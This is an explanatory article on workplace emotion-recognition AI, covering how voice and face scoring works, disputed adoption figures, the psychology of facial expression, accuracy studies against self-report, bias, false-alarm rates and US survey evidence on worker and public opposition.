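# Emotion-reading AI at work: who accepts it, who resists it, and why

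## What is emotion AI at work, and where is it used?

Emotion AI is software designed to infer a person's emotion, mood or stress from their face, voice, body signals, writing or behaviour. Psychologists dispute whether software can do this. Some employers use it on job applicants, and others use it on existing staff. It is also called emotion recognition, affect recognition or affective computing. Affective computing is the research field the products came from, which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s to build machines that could recognise and respond to human feeling.

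Employers wanted to know what their workers felt long before they had software for it. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) traces this interest to the 1920s, when firms began using surveys and interviews to bring out sentiments workers kept to themselves. Personality tests were common by the 1960s, and so were lie detectors by the late 1970s, including some that analysed stress in the voice. A 1988 US law stopped most private employers from using lie detectors. Meanwhile, employers were making more use of electronic monitoring, which means collecting data on workers by technical means, whether or not an algorithm acts on the data. Keystroke logs, screen captures and phone monitoring all date from the 1980s. Emotion AI uses this kind of monitoring to try to find out what workers feel.

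### From a phone call to a score

Call centres were the main early users of emotion AI. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, a submission to the Dutch data protection authority, the American privacy group EPIC describes these systems as a series of steps that starts with a source, such as text, audio or video, and ends with a named emotion.

When an agent answers a complaint, the phone system records the call and the software separates the agent's voice from the customer's. It then cuts the agent's audio into short slices and measures the pitch, the loudness, and how the sound's energy is spread across high and low frequencies in each one. It measures pace by counting syllables or words per second. Engineers call these measurements features. *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, a textbook by Fu (2025), treats extracting features and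 analysing them as separate topics. In a system built that way, the model that judges the agent's mood receives only the features, which don't include what the customer was complaining about.

Next, the model turns the features into a label, which it has learned to do from examples that were already labeled. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how Zenus, a company that works with faces, trained its system. Engineers gave the system a huge set of facial expressions, each labeled with a feeling, and later checked its results in live tests against what people said they had felt when the camera took their picture. Voice models learn in much the same way from clips of speech.

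The model usually outputs a set of probabilities. Suppose that for one ten-second stretch of the call it gives "stressed" 0.6, "calm" 0.3 and "angry" 0.1. If the vendor has set the threshold at 0.5, that stretch counts as stressed. A six-minute call has 36 such stretches, and if nine of them count as stressed, the dashboard might show a stress score of 25 out of 100. (These numbers are invented, and products calculate scores differently.) The score doesn't show why those stretches counted as stressed, so a supervisor can't tell from it whether the customer was shouting or the agent had a cold.

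A person or a program then acts on the score. The software may prompt the agent to slow down during the call. A manager may bring up the score in a monthly review. A second program may combine it with call length and customer ratings, and use the total to rank agents or assign shifts.

### Where it sits within algorithmic management

That last case is an example of algorithmic management, which means using software to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring, rating, hiring, disciplining or dismissing. Emotion AI can supply one of its inputs, but most of what algorithmic management does needs no emotional data. For example, a warehouse system can assign the next item to the closest picker without any data on how the picker feels. Emotion AI can also be used without any management, as when a wristband estimates stress and shows the result only to its wearer.

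*The trouble with emotion-reading AI* (2026) lists "algorithmic affect management" among the names for the technology. The phrase suits systems where emotion AI and algorithmic management overlap, with software both inferring a worker's feelings and helping decide what to do about them. The distinction between the two matters for evidence on public opinion, because many of the studies cited on emotion AI asked only about algorithmic management. A person who doesn't mind software drawing up the rota may strongly object to it scoring their tone of voice.

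### Faces, voices, wearables and text

Emotion AI has used voice at work for longer than any other input. CallFinder, for example, analyses the emotions of both customers and agents during calls, according to *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (*Interactions*, 2025) by Nazanin Andalibi, who studies the technology at the University of Michigan.

Cameras are used mostly in hiring and driving. In hiring, applicants record answers to set questions, and software analyses the video. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes truck cameras that use software from Visage Technologies to look for signs of fatigue or lost concentration in the driver's face. Tiredness is hardly an emotion in the everyday sense, but the method is similar to that used for reading moods, and the report suggests that this kind of monitoring could spread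 from trucks to offices.

Wearables include badges, watches, headsets and helmets. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* describes an older British trial in which staff at Deloitte, a high-street bank, a retailer and parts of the National Health Service wore lanyard badges from the company Humanyze. The badges tracked location and body language, and estimated stress from tone of voice.

Employers can analyse text without new hardware because they already hold their employees' emails and chat messages. Roemmich and colleagues describe workforce analytics programs that combine these messages with other company data to infer sentiment or wellbeing, sometimes without the employee knowing. They also describe security software that uses inferred emotions to look for insider threats, or staff who might harm the organisation.

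Employers can use the same emotion data for different purposes. An estimate of stress from a worker's voice can be used for live coaching, performance ratings, wellbeing programmes or hiring decisions, and the worker may have no way of knowing which. Much depends on who sees the result. In some products that Roemmich and colleagues discuss, supervisors and department heads have access, while security tools tend to limit access to fewer people.

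### How many employers use it?

The most common figure is that more than half of large American employers use emotion AI. Andalibi (2024) made this claim in *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, an article for a general audience, and added that the practice grew during the pandemic. The university's site also carried the article. OECD's *Workplace Emotion-Tracking AI Raises Privacy and Discrimination Concerns* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, then repeated the claim as fact, which made it appear to have a second source.

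Judging by the order of the links in Andalibi's article, the claim rests on "The future of employee monitoring" by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In 2018, Gartner surveyed 239 large corporations about what it called nontraditional monitoring. CFN's *Workplace tracking is growing fast. Most workers don’t seem very concerned* reports that more than 50% used it, up from 30% in 2015. Examples included examining who meets with whom, analysing the text of emails and social-media messages, going through automated phone transcripts and collecting genetic data. *Watching the Workers*, from SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, gives a slightly different Gartner figure of 46% for 2018, with well over half expected in 2019. Its examples are email text, computer usage and employees' movements.

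The survey measured monitoring in general, so its total doesn't show how many companies used emotion AI. Some of those companies may have run their emails through software that scores sentiment, which would be emotion AI, but the total would also include companies that only tracked who met whom.

A second 50% figure is in circulation, and it may have helped the first one spread. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that half of US employers would be using emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. Unlike the first figure, this one is about emotion AI, but it is a forecast from a 2021 Gartner paper rather than a count of employers.

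The numbers for electronic monitoring are better and more recent. Brian Kropp of Gartner told WorkLife (2022) that about 30% of the medium and large organisations Gartner assesses had tracking systems before the pandemic and more than 60% had them afterwards. IT Brew's *When monitoring employees be ready to answer why* (2026) summarises a September 2025 Gartner report in which 69% of respondents said their organisation monitored them and 35% said it examined activity on work devices such as laptops and phones.

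These figures are a poor proxy for algorithmic management because they can overstate or understate it. One firm may log keystrokes that only a human manager looks at, while another may let software schedule shifts without monitoring anyone. Research on AI and employment doesn't fill the gap. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review with a short section on algorithmic management, notes that few of the studies it covers assess how far firms have actually adopted AI tools.

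Market forecasts don't show how widely emotion AI is used at work. Allwork.Space's *Emotion-Reading AI Is Entering The Workplace, Raising New Questions About Employee Privacy* (2026) reports that the consultancy Korn Ferry puts the emotion AI market at under $3 billion today and around $9 billion by 2030. Andalibi's article in Interactions cites a forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032, about fifty times Korn Ferry's 2030 figure. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) gives roughly $23 billion for 2022, more than seven times Korn Ferry's figure for today. The forecasters are presumably counting different things, and sales to advertisers or carmakers don't measure use in offices.

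Nobody seems to have a sound estimate of the share of employers that use emotion AI. It would be hard to measure because employers have reasons to keep quiet, and workers often don't know, since a company can feed data it already collects into a new tool without telling them.

### Patents and sales claims

Patents also give a misleading impression of how far emotion AI has come. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists several from the largest technology companies. Microsoft filed one for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon one for tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia one for inferring emotions from audio. Meta's covers a wearable that would record its owner all day and infer feelings from sighs and laughter, according to Toohey's *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*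 (2026). According to the URL of the 404 Media article that broke the story, the device would also watch people take their medication, so Meta may not have intended it mainly for the office.

A patent filing shows that a company wants to own an idea, but not that a product exists or that any employer has bought one. The inventor also does not have to test the idea on people the way a drug company must test a drug. Andalibi proposes that the US patent office should start asking applicants for evidence of how they have evaluated such systems and on which populations.

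Patents are a useful record of what inventors imagine employers will want. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) analysed 86 patent applications for emotion AI at work. The stated benefits included wellbeing, safety, productivity and help deciding whom to promote or fire. According to one application, an employer could use the information for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting those with a positive attitude towards customers.

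Vendors' descriptions need the same caution. Another study that Andalibi draws on in Interactions examined public information from 229 companies that offer emotion AI for employment, and found promises of unbiased hiring and of revealing who a future employee truly is. With that many sellers, there must be some buyers, but the sales pages can't show how many there are or whether they kept using the product after a trial.

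### What people say and what they do

Research on whether workers accept emotion AI uses "acceptance" to mean either what people tell researchers, such as whether they would be willing to work under a system, or what they do, such as wearing the badge or leaving the job. Resistance can also be either a stated attitude or a behaviour.

Most of the evidence is of the first kind. Corvite and colleagues gave 395 American adults vignettes, short descriptions of possible uses of emotion AI at work, and asked them to write down the benefits and concerns they saw. (In a vignette experiment, researchers also vary the details of the scenario to measure how each one affects the answers.) Some participants said they would quit or refuse a job over it, and others said they would fake the right expression for the system. These are people's predictions about themselves, and they could say they would quit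 without having to do it.

Workers' behaviour can suggest something different from their survey answers. In the British badge trial, 90% of the workers opted in, but that doesn't necessarily mean 90% approved, because their employer was asking. One participant in the survey by Corvite and colleagues called employees' consent "largely illusory" for this reason. Some resistance also shows up only in what people do. Kropp told WorkLife about bankers at Barclays who found that a few books on a chair would confuse the sensors that recorded whether anyone was sitting there. Those sensors detected presence, not emotion, but a questionnaire about attitudes would probably have missed this kind of resistance.

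Survey results also depend on who answered. In a representative sample, researchers choose or weight respondents to match a population, but only on stated traits. In a convenience sample, they take whoever is easy to reach, often students or visitors to a website, who may differ from other people in ways that affect their answers. Corvite and colleagues recruited 300 respondents through Prolific, an online platform for paid survey-takers, and balanced them to the US population by age, sex and race or ethnicity. People who sign up to answer surveys online may still be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, sex and race or ethnicity.

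The study's sample is only partly representative. Of the 395 people whose answers the team analysed, 289 came from the balanced group. The researchers separately recruited the other 106, who were people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness, because they expected these groups to face more harm and feared that a balanced sample alone would obscure their views. This is a sensible way to learn what these workers worry about, but percentages of all 395 can't be used as estimates for American adults, because the sample deliberately includes more of the people most likely to object. The 15 workers whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed, for about 90 minutes each, are even less representative. Only six knew that they had been subject to emotion AI at work, so the others had to imagine it.

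## Can software tell how a worker feels?

Suppose the call-centre software gives an agent a stress score of 25 out of 100. A manager can rely on that score only if the software measured the agent's voice correctly, labelled it as a human listener would, and chose a label that matches what the agent felt. The evidence that software can do this is good for the first step, mixed for the second and weak for the third.

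Measuring a worker's face and voice is easier than labelling the emotion. A camera can pick up a lowered brow, and a microphone can pick up a rise in pitch. Poor light or a turned head causes mistakes, but anyone can find them by checking the recording. Labelling is harder because people disagree about what a lowered brow means, though researchers can test a label by asking more people. Nobody can check a feeling this way, so researchers usually ask the person what they feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces, lists several problems with self-report, including that people may be unaware of what they feel or unable to put it into words. Self-report is still the best check available, although employees also have reasons not to tell their employer the truth.

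Many training data sets contain only observers' labels. Someone looked at a photograph or listened to a clip and wrote down "angry", but nobody asked the person recorded how they felt. If a developer reports that a system is 87% accurate, the figure may mean only that the system agreed with the observers 87% of the time. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers also often call this kind of agreement accuracy. Even a model that always agreed with observers would be wrong about a worker's feelings whenever the observers were wrong.

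### Two theories of what a face shows

Most commercial face-reading follows basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman did the most to develop. In this theory, people everywhere share a small set of emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and each has its own facial expression. Ekman asked people from a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognised Americans' posed expressions too, according to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of this research.

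Basic emotion theory predicts that, in every culture, scowls accompany anger much more than they accompany anything else. It allows that angry people don't always scowl, since they may suppress the expression or follow local rules about what to show, as a shop assistant does when smiling at a rude customer. If the theory is right, emotion AI has a real signal to look for, even if workers sometimes hide it.

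Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the 2019 review, proposed a rival theory, called constructed emotion. On her account, "anger" names a variety of episodes that the brain constructs from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. An angry person may scowl, cry, laugh or go quiet, and none of these is the true expression of anger. The theory predicts that links between faces and feelings are weak and vary with context and culture. A better camera wouldn't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the face. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) compares the observer's role in the two views. On the basic view, the emotion is there to be recognised, whoever is looking, while on the constructivist view, the observer supplies part of the meaning.

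Barrett's favourite illustration, which she uses again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of a woman who seems to be in distress. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Supporters and critics of basic emotion theory are closer than they may sound. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend the theory, have written that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they explain that the theory began with faces partly because researchers at the time worked with still photographs and video. It now also covers voice, gaze, posture and touch, and how an expression unfolds over time. So a product that matches a single frame of video to one of seven emotion words relies on a version of the theory that even its defenders no longer hold.

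### How often the face matches the feeling

Barrett and colleagues set out four tests an expression must pass before anyone can use it to diagnose an emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if people usually scowl when they are angry, and a specific one if they rarely scowl otherwise. It generalises if both hold across cultures and situations, including outside the laboratory. It is valid if the people who scowl really are angry. Researchers almost never test validity because they have no independent way to establish whether someone is angry.

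In a typical experiment, researchers show people something that should provoke an emotion, film their faces and record which muscles move. Barrett and colleagues found that people made the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face. They could say little about how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, because most studies don't report it. An employer would need that figure most, since it determines how many workers the software will wrongly label angry.

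People match the textbook faces much better when they pose. Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short scenarios and posed the faces they thought they would make. Together with a similar study in Canada and Gabon, it gave moderate to strong evidence of a shared pose for anger, fear and surprise. These poses show what people believe an angry face looks like, and software trained on posed photographs will reproduce that belief. Even professional actors vary when they have a detailed situation to act out. In scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*.

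The best figures come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) measured how often each of the six classic emotions came with its predicted face. On average, the full expression appeared in a proportion of 0.13, or about one episode in eight, and the figure rose to 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. Differences in reported feeling therefore account for about 9% of the differences in expression (0.30 squared). The match was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

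Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It mainly argues that the link between emotions and predicted faces is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also says the meta-analysis left some relevant studies out of its main results, including ones that follow the same person from moment to moment, and that including them would have strengthened the link.

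Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is substantial for a psychologist asking whether faces and feelings are connected at all, but it gives a manager little help in telling whether a particular worker is angry. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a later review, describes the link as better than chance but weak and variable, and cites people from both sides in support.

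A system that learned one worker's habits might do better than one that compares everybody to the same template. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, compared each player's feelings after different points in a match. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and its expression was 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. Each extra step in how good a player felt after winning a point nearly doubled the odds that two coders would both see a positive expression. But tennis players have strong feelings and little reason to hide them. Results from judo may be less encouraging. In two studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, only 8 of 55 winning fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. All eight in the first study were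 interacting with someone at the time.

### Do expressions mean the same thing everywhere?

The largest study on the other side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020). With colleagues at Google, Cowen and Keltner used one neural network to score facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries, and others to classify what was happening in each video. Expressions that people associate with amusement appeared more often in videos of practical jokes, those associated with awe in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph in videos of sporting events. About 70% of these links between expression and context were shared across 12 world regions.

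A network looking at the whole video might use the faces to guess the setting, so for half of the videos the team identified the setting from the title and description alone, and still found the same pattern. Keltner told Anwar, who wrote up the study for the University of California, that the result supports Darwin's theory that facial expression of emotion is universal. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, are a little more cautious. They note that up to 30% of the pattern varied between regions, and that neighbouring regions were generally more alike.

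This is strong evidence that facial expressions aren't random and that culture doesn't determine all of them. It is much weaker evidence about felt emotion, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The team chose untrained annotators to teach the network how an average person would see each expression. A guest who smiles at a wedding may be happy, polite or aware of the camera, and the smile would count towards the 70% in each case.

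For a later experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers collected 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to emotional videos, and also asked them what they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 different dimensions of experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that faces carry almost no information about feelings. However, individuals differed very widely in what they felt. The videos were also chosen to move people, which makes this an easier test than reading the faces of people filling in spreadsheets.

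Other work has looked at whether people agree on what an expression means, which is separate from whether the person making it has the feeling. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings, most of them shared across six countries. Results from small-scale societies give less support to the idea that expressions are universal. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Barrett's review, reports that Trobriand Islanders took the wide-eyed face that Westerners call fear as a sign that the person meant to attack.

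Employers are more likely to encounter smaller differences, between people who all work in modern offices. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese participants could copy all the textbook expressions from photographs, but when given only a scenario, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, people in East Asian cultures are often worse than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. According to the same paper, Westerners tend to associate a broad smile with competence, but in Eastern cultures it may suggest naivety or incompetence. Video interview software that rewards smiling could apply the Western interpretation to hiring decisions anywhere.

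### What newer models have changed

Most of the research above predates the large models that now handle images, sound and text together. These models have become very good at labelling faces the way observers do. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions. They scored agreement on the five emotions the experts agreed about most, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement between two experts was 0.468. The models averaged 0.425 against an individual expert when they wrote out their ratings as text. When the researchers asked one yes/no question per emotion and used the probability the model gave to "yes", the average rose to 0.553, and all eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did.

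On this task, the models have surpassed individual human experts, and earlier findings that they did no better than guessing may be largely due to how researchers asked the question. However, the portraits came from image generators, so no one in them felt anything, and Hallmen and colleagues say the ratings record what observers saw. Agreement among the experts was only about 0.20 across all 40 emotions. The improvement was also small and inconsistent on photographs of real people posing.

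It's unclear how far progress on reading faces carries over to other inputs. In *EmotionHallucer* (2025), multimodal models did best on written questions about emotion, worse on images, and worst on audio and video. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. But subjectivity and context were still among the field's central challenges in November 2026, according to a survey by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

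### Voices, messages and heartbeats

Speech conveys emotion through both words and tone, and a system can do well on a test using only one. Speech data sets differ in how much emotion the words alone reveal, and researchers have rarely measured this, according to *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). If a test is full of clips of people saying they are furious, a high score doesn't show that the software can recognize anger from tone.

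El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, scored voice and text models against outside listeners' labels and speakers' own ratings. They trained the models on podcast clips labelled by listeners, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own state straight after talking. The ratings covered activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

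The speech model scored 0.48 on activation (how energized a speaker feels) against listeners' labels, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Results were better for valence (how positive or negative the feeling is), where most models scored around 0.3 against self-report. A general-purpose language model with no special training scored 0.34 working from the transcript. The human listeners did no better than the software. Their labels agreed with the speakers' at about -0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence, so the models had learned to detect roughly what listeners detect, which is little of what speakers report feeling.

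The activation result is bad news for stress scores based on tone of voice, because activation is what separates a stressed agent from one who is just gloomy. (On a second set of recordings, the speech model reached 0.53 for activation. But the conversations were acted, and the speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which probably made them partly observers of themselves.)

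The exception was when speakers talked about something of great personal importance, where the language model's agreement on valence reached 0.8 in the monologues. Agreement fell to near zero when the subject mattered little to the speaker. The exact figures need some caution, because the same model had judged how important each subject was and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgements by hand. But the pattern makes sense, and it's discouraging for call centres, where agents talk mostly about customers' concerns, such as a broadband bill, rather than their own.

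Software has similar limits when it reads text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labeled each of their own posts from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Five large language models and six human readers tried to match the writers' labels. The score combines the share of guessed labels that were correct with the share of the writer's labels that were guessed, and 1 is again perfect. The models averaged 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and readers from other groups averaged 0.28.

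The models beat people mainly by finding more of the emotions that authors had named. They were no more precise than the human readers who were more similar to the author; for both, only about 38% of labels matched the author's on average. The models tested are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better. The test also doesn't quite measure felt emotion, since authors labelled what they thought their posts expressed. Work messages are likely to be harder than social media posts, because people writing to a manager tend to leave their feelings out.

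Wristbands and chest straps measure bodily signals instead of expressions. This avoids the problem of polite smiles, but bodily signals are ambiguous too. Barrett and colleagues report that hundreds of experiments have not found a set of bodily changes that identifies any one emotion. Blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in many other emotional states. Individual studies often find a pattern that separates one emotion from another, but the pattern tends to differ from study to study.

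Stress is a more promising target than anger, because physical arousal shows up in the heartbeat. In one workplace study, heart monitor readings suggested that people were less stressed when they weren't using email. That finding can help a company decide how to handle email, but it's much harder to tell what a fast heartbeat means for one worker at a particular moment. The worker may be worried about a deadline, be pleased about a promotion or have just climbed the stairs.

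### A working day in front of the webcam

Very few studies have compared software's readings with workers' own accounts during ordinary work. The most useful, *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), followed 15 people at a large technology company, mostly in research jobs, for one day each. Software classified each person's expression on a webcam as one of seven emotions or "neutral". Participants also kept a diary, noting about every half hour what they were doing and how they felt. This produced 215 moments with both a software reading and a diary entry, which the researchers sorted into positive, neutral and negative.

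The two matched 35.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three categories at random. The emotion detector's developers had reported an accuracy of about 87%, measured against labels that online workers had given to pictures of faces. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure. It does show that an employer can learn little about the people in the office from how often the software agrees with observers.

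The software struggled partly because people at a computer hardly move their faces. For 11 of the 15 participants, "neutral" was the leading label all day, so the researchers had to set it aside to find any variation. The remaining labels were often wrong for mundane reasons. The software labelled one participant's yawns as surprise. Another participant, who is short and sits far from the screen, looked up at it with an expression that the software labelled as anger. A third suspected that the software had labelled their glances at people walking past the office as contempt.

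Kaur and colleagues then tried to improve the match. Looking for sudden rises in an emotion instead of the leading emotion gave a match of 36.3%. They also used mouse and keyboard activity and distance from the screen to work out when someone was absorbed in a task. They counted negative or neutral readings at those times as positive, because people had explained that they looked unhappy when concentrating. That brought the match to 58.6%, the highest they reached. The rule came partly from interviews with the same 15 people, so it might do worse on anybody else. Most of the improvement came from knowing that the person was busy, which software could detect without a camera.

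When the participants looked over charts of their day, they judged that the tool had described 85% of the moments accurately. The researchers warn against taking this figure at face value, because participants were judging the activity data as well as the emotion labels, and many had expected very little. Still, the same people had written diary entries that mostly disagreed with the emotion readings. The 85% figure may be the most worrying in the study, because if workers find a plausible chart this convincing about their own feelings, a manager who wasn't there is unlikely to be more sceptical.

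The study covered one tool, one company and 15 days of work in total. A current model might well label the faces better, but many of these workers had feelings that didn't show.

### Whose feelings does software misread?

Some groups of workers have more reason than others to fear being misread. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, all nine women had "sadness" as a baseline label, meaning the software detected some sadness for at least 90% of the day. Most of the six men did not have this label. The researchers treat this as a real difference in how women and men express emotion, in line with earlier psychology research. It could also be a fault in the software, and the researchers had no way to tell which. Either way, a manager who saw only the dashboard would conclude that the women were unhappy.

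The usual check for racial bias is whether a model performs equally well for different groups. Cowen and Prasad report that theirs did, on a set of 1,500 images. But that test uses observers' labels as the right answers. If observers tend to see anger in Black faces that they wouldn't see in white ones, a model that copies those labels will score equally well for both groups and still be biased. To catch this, someone would have to ask the people in the pictures what they felt.

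Li and colleagues found that readers understood authors better when they shared the author's age group, gender and race, which suggests that it matters who labels the training data. Telling the language models about the author's background also helped, but only marginally.

There is much less evidence on disability, and the concern is based mostly on how the tools work. Parkinson's disease can make a face less mobile, and facial paralysis can make it asymmetrical. A stammer changes the pauses and pace that voice software measures. An autistic worker may avoid looking at the camera or speak in a flatter tone than colleagues. In each case, the software may measure the face or voice correctly but then compare it with those of people who don't have the condition. Workers' own reports aren't a perfect check either, because some people have difficulty putting feelings into words, a trait psychologists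 call alexithymia.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms if it's looking for something uncommon. Suppose an employer uses emotion AI to find distressed staff among 1,000 workers, of whom 50 are distressed. Suppose also that the tool is right 80% of the time, both for people who are distressed and for people who aren't. (These numbers are invented, and 80% is generous given the results above.)

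The tool will flag 40 of the 50 distressed workers and miss the other 10. It will also flag 20% of the 950 who are fine, which is 190 people. That makes 230 flags, of which 40 are correct:

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

Suppose a tool that is 80% accurate for both distressed and non-distressed workers screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are distressed. It would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 190, so about five out of six of the people flagged would not be distressed. Expecting 80% of the flags to be right confuses how often distressed people look distressed with how often people who look distressed are distressed. Barrett and colleagues describe this mistake as a problem of reverse inference. A manager who sees a flag needs the second probability, which depends on how common distress is. If half of the workers were distressed, about 80% of the flags would be right.

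Catching more of the distressed workers barely makes the tool's flags more reliable. Even if it found all 50, only 21% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps more. For half of its flags to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag only about 4% of the workers who are fine. Few studies of facial expression report the figure an employer would need to work this out.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. A flagged worker in the example is still more than three times as likely to be distressed as a worker picked at random, which might justify sending every flagged worker a note about counselling. But a flag would be a poor basis for a conversation about performance, and a worse one for dismissal.

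Flags are less reliable for workers whose resting faces the software tends to read as unhappy. If 5 out of 100 such workers are distressed and the false-alarm rate for this group is 40%, a tool that detects 4 of the 5 will also flag 38 workers who are not distressed. Fewer than one in ten of its flags on this group will be right.

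## How many people accept it, and under what conditions?

In a December 2022 survey of 11,004 US adults, 70% opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' facial expressions, 9% favoured it, and about a fifth were unsure (Pew Research Center, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, 2023).

Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its results more trustworthy than those from panels that anyone can join. The margin of sampling error is only 1.4 percentage points, but refusals are a bigger worry. Pew Research Center (2023) puts the cumulative response rate at 4%, after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers by age, education, party and many other traits, but weighting can't correct the results if panel members mind being studied less than the people who refused.

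The question measured approval of a practice, which is different from willingness to work under it, because many people tolerate things at work that they disapprove of.

Pew asked about other uses in the same survey, some involving face recognition and others involving AI in general:

| What the employer would do | Oppose (%) | Favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse facial expressions with face recognition | 70 | 9 |
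| Track breaks with face recognition | 52 | 25 |
| Track attendance with face recognition | 35 | 45 |
| Let AI make final hiring decisions | 71 | 7 |
| Use AI analysis to decide whom to fire | 55 | 14 |
| Use AI analysis to decide whom to promote | 47 | 22 |
| Use AI to evaluate how well people do their jobs | 39 | 31 |
| Use AI to analyse how retail workers interact with customers | 37 | 34 |
| Use AI to monitor driving on work trips | 34 | 43 |

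The first three rows all involve face recognition. Twice as many people object to using it to analyse expressions as to using it to record attendance, so dislike of face recognition itself can explain only part of the 70%. People object to reading expressions about as strongly as to AI choosing who gets a job, even though reading an expression doesn't decide anything by itself.

The other rows cover algorithmic management, where opinion is much more mixed. In the same survey, 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. A poll on "AI at work" that averaged all these uses together would hide how unpopular expression analysis is.

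Wording probably matters a lot too. Only 37% opposed using AI to analyse how retail workers interact with customers, which could mean counting how often staff greet people or scoring their smiles and tone of voice. A vendor selling software that scores smiles and tone could truthfully describe it in the words of Pew's question, and might meet about half the opposition. Pew's item on faces, as the report describes it, doesn't mention emotions either, so some respondents may have pictured software that checks whether a cashier is smiling, and others software that guesses whether the cashier is depressed. The 70% figure also isn't a guide to opinions on software that analyses voices or messages.

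### Would accurate software change people's minds?

In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace*, a chapter of the same report, 73% of Americans said that employers' face recognition would misinterpret workers' expressions, including 30% who said it definitely would. Only 9% thought it wouldn't. Fewer expected it to mistake one worker for another (53%) or to recognise some skin tones better than others (51%).

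Since 70% oppose expression analysis and 73% expect mistakes, at least 43% of adults must hold both views. Pew didn't ask those people whether they would accept a system that worked. Some probably would, but accuracy wouldn't remove every objection. When Pew asked about employers using AI to collect and analyse information about how people do their jobs, 81% said workers would feel inappropriately watched, and about two-thirds expected employers to misuse the data. Software that always read a worker's mood correctly might worsen both worries.

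When Pew ran its survey four years ago, only 14% of respondents had heard a lot about face recognition at work, and 38% had heard nothing. Those who had heard something were more likely both to favour and to oppose each use, because fewer of them were unsure. If people have since heard more about the technology, support and opposition may both have grown.

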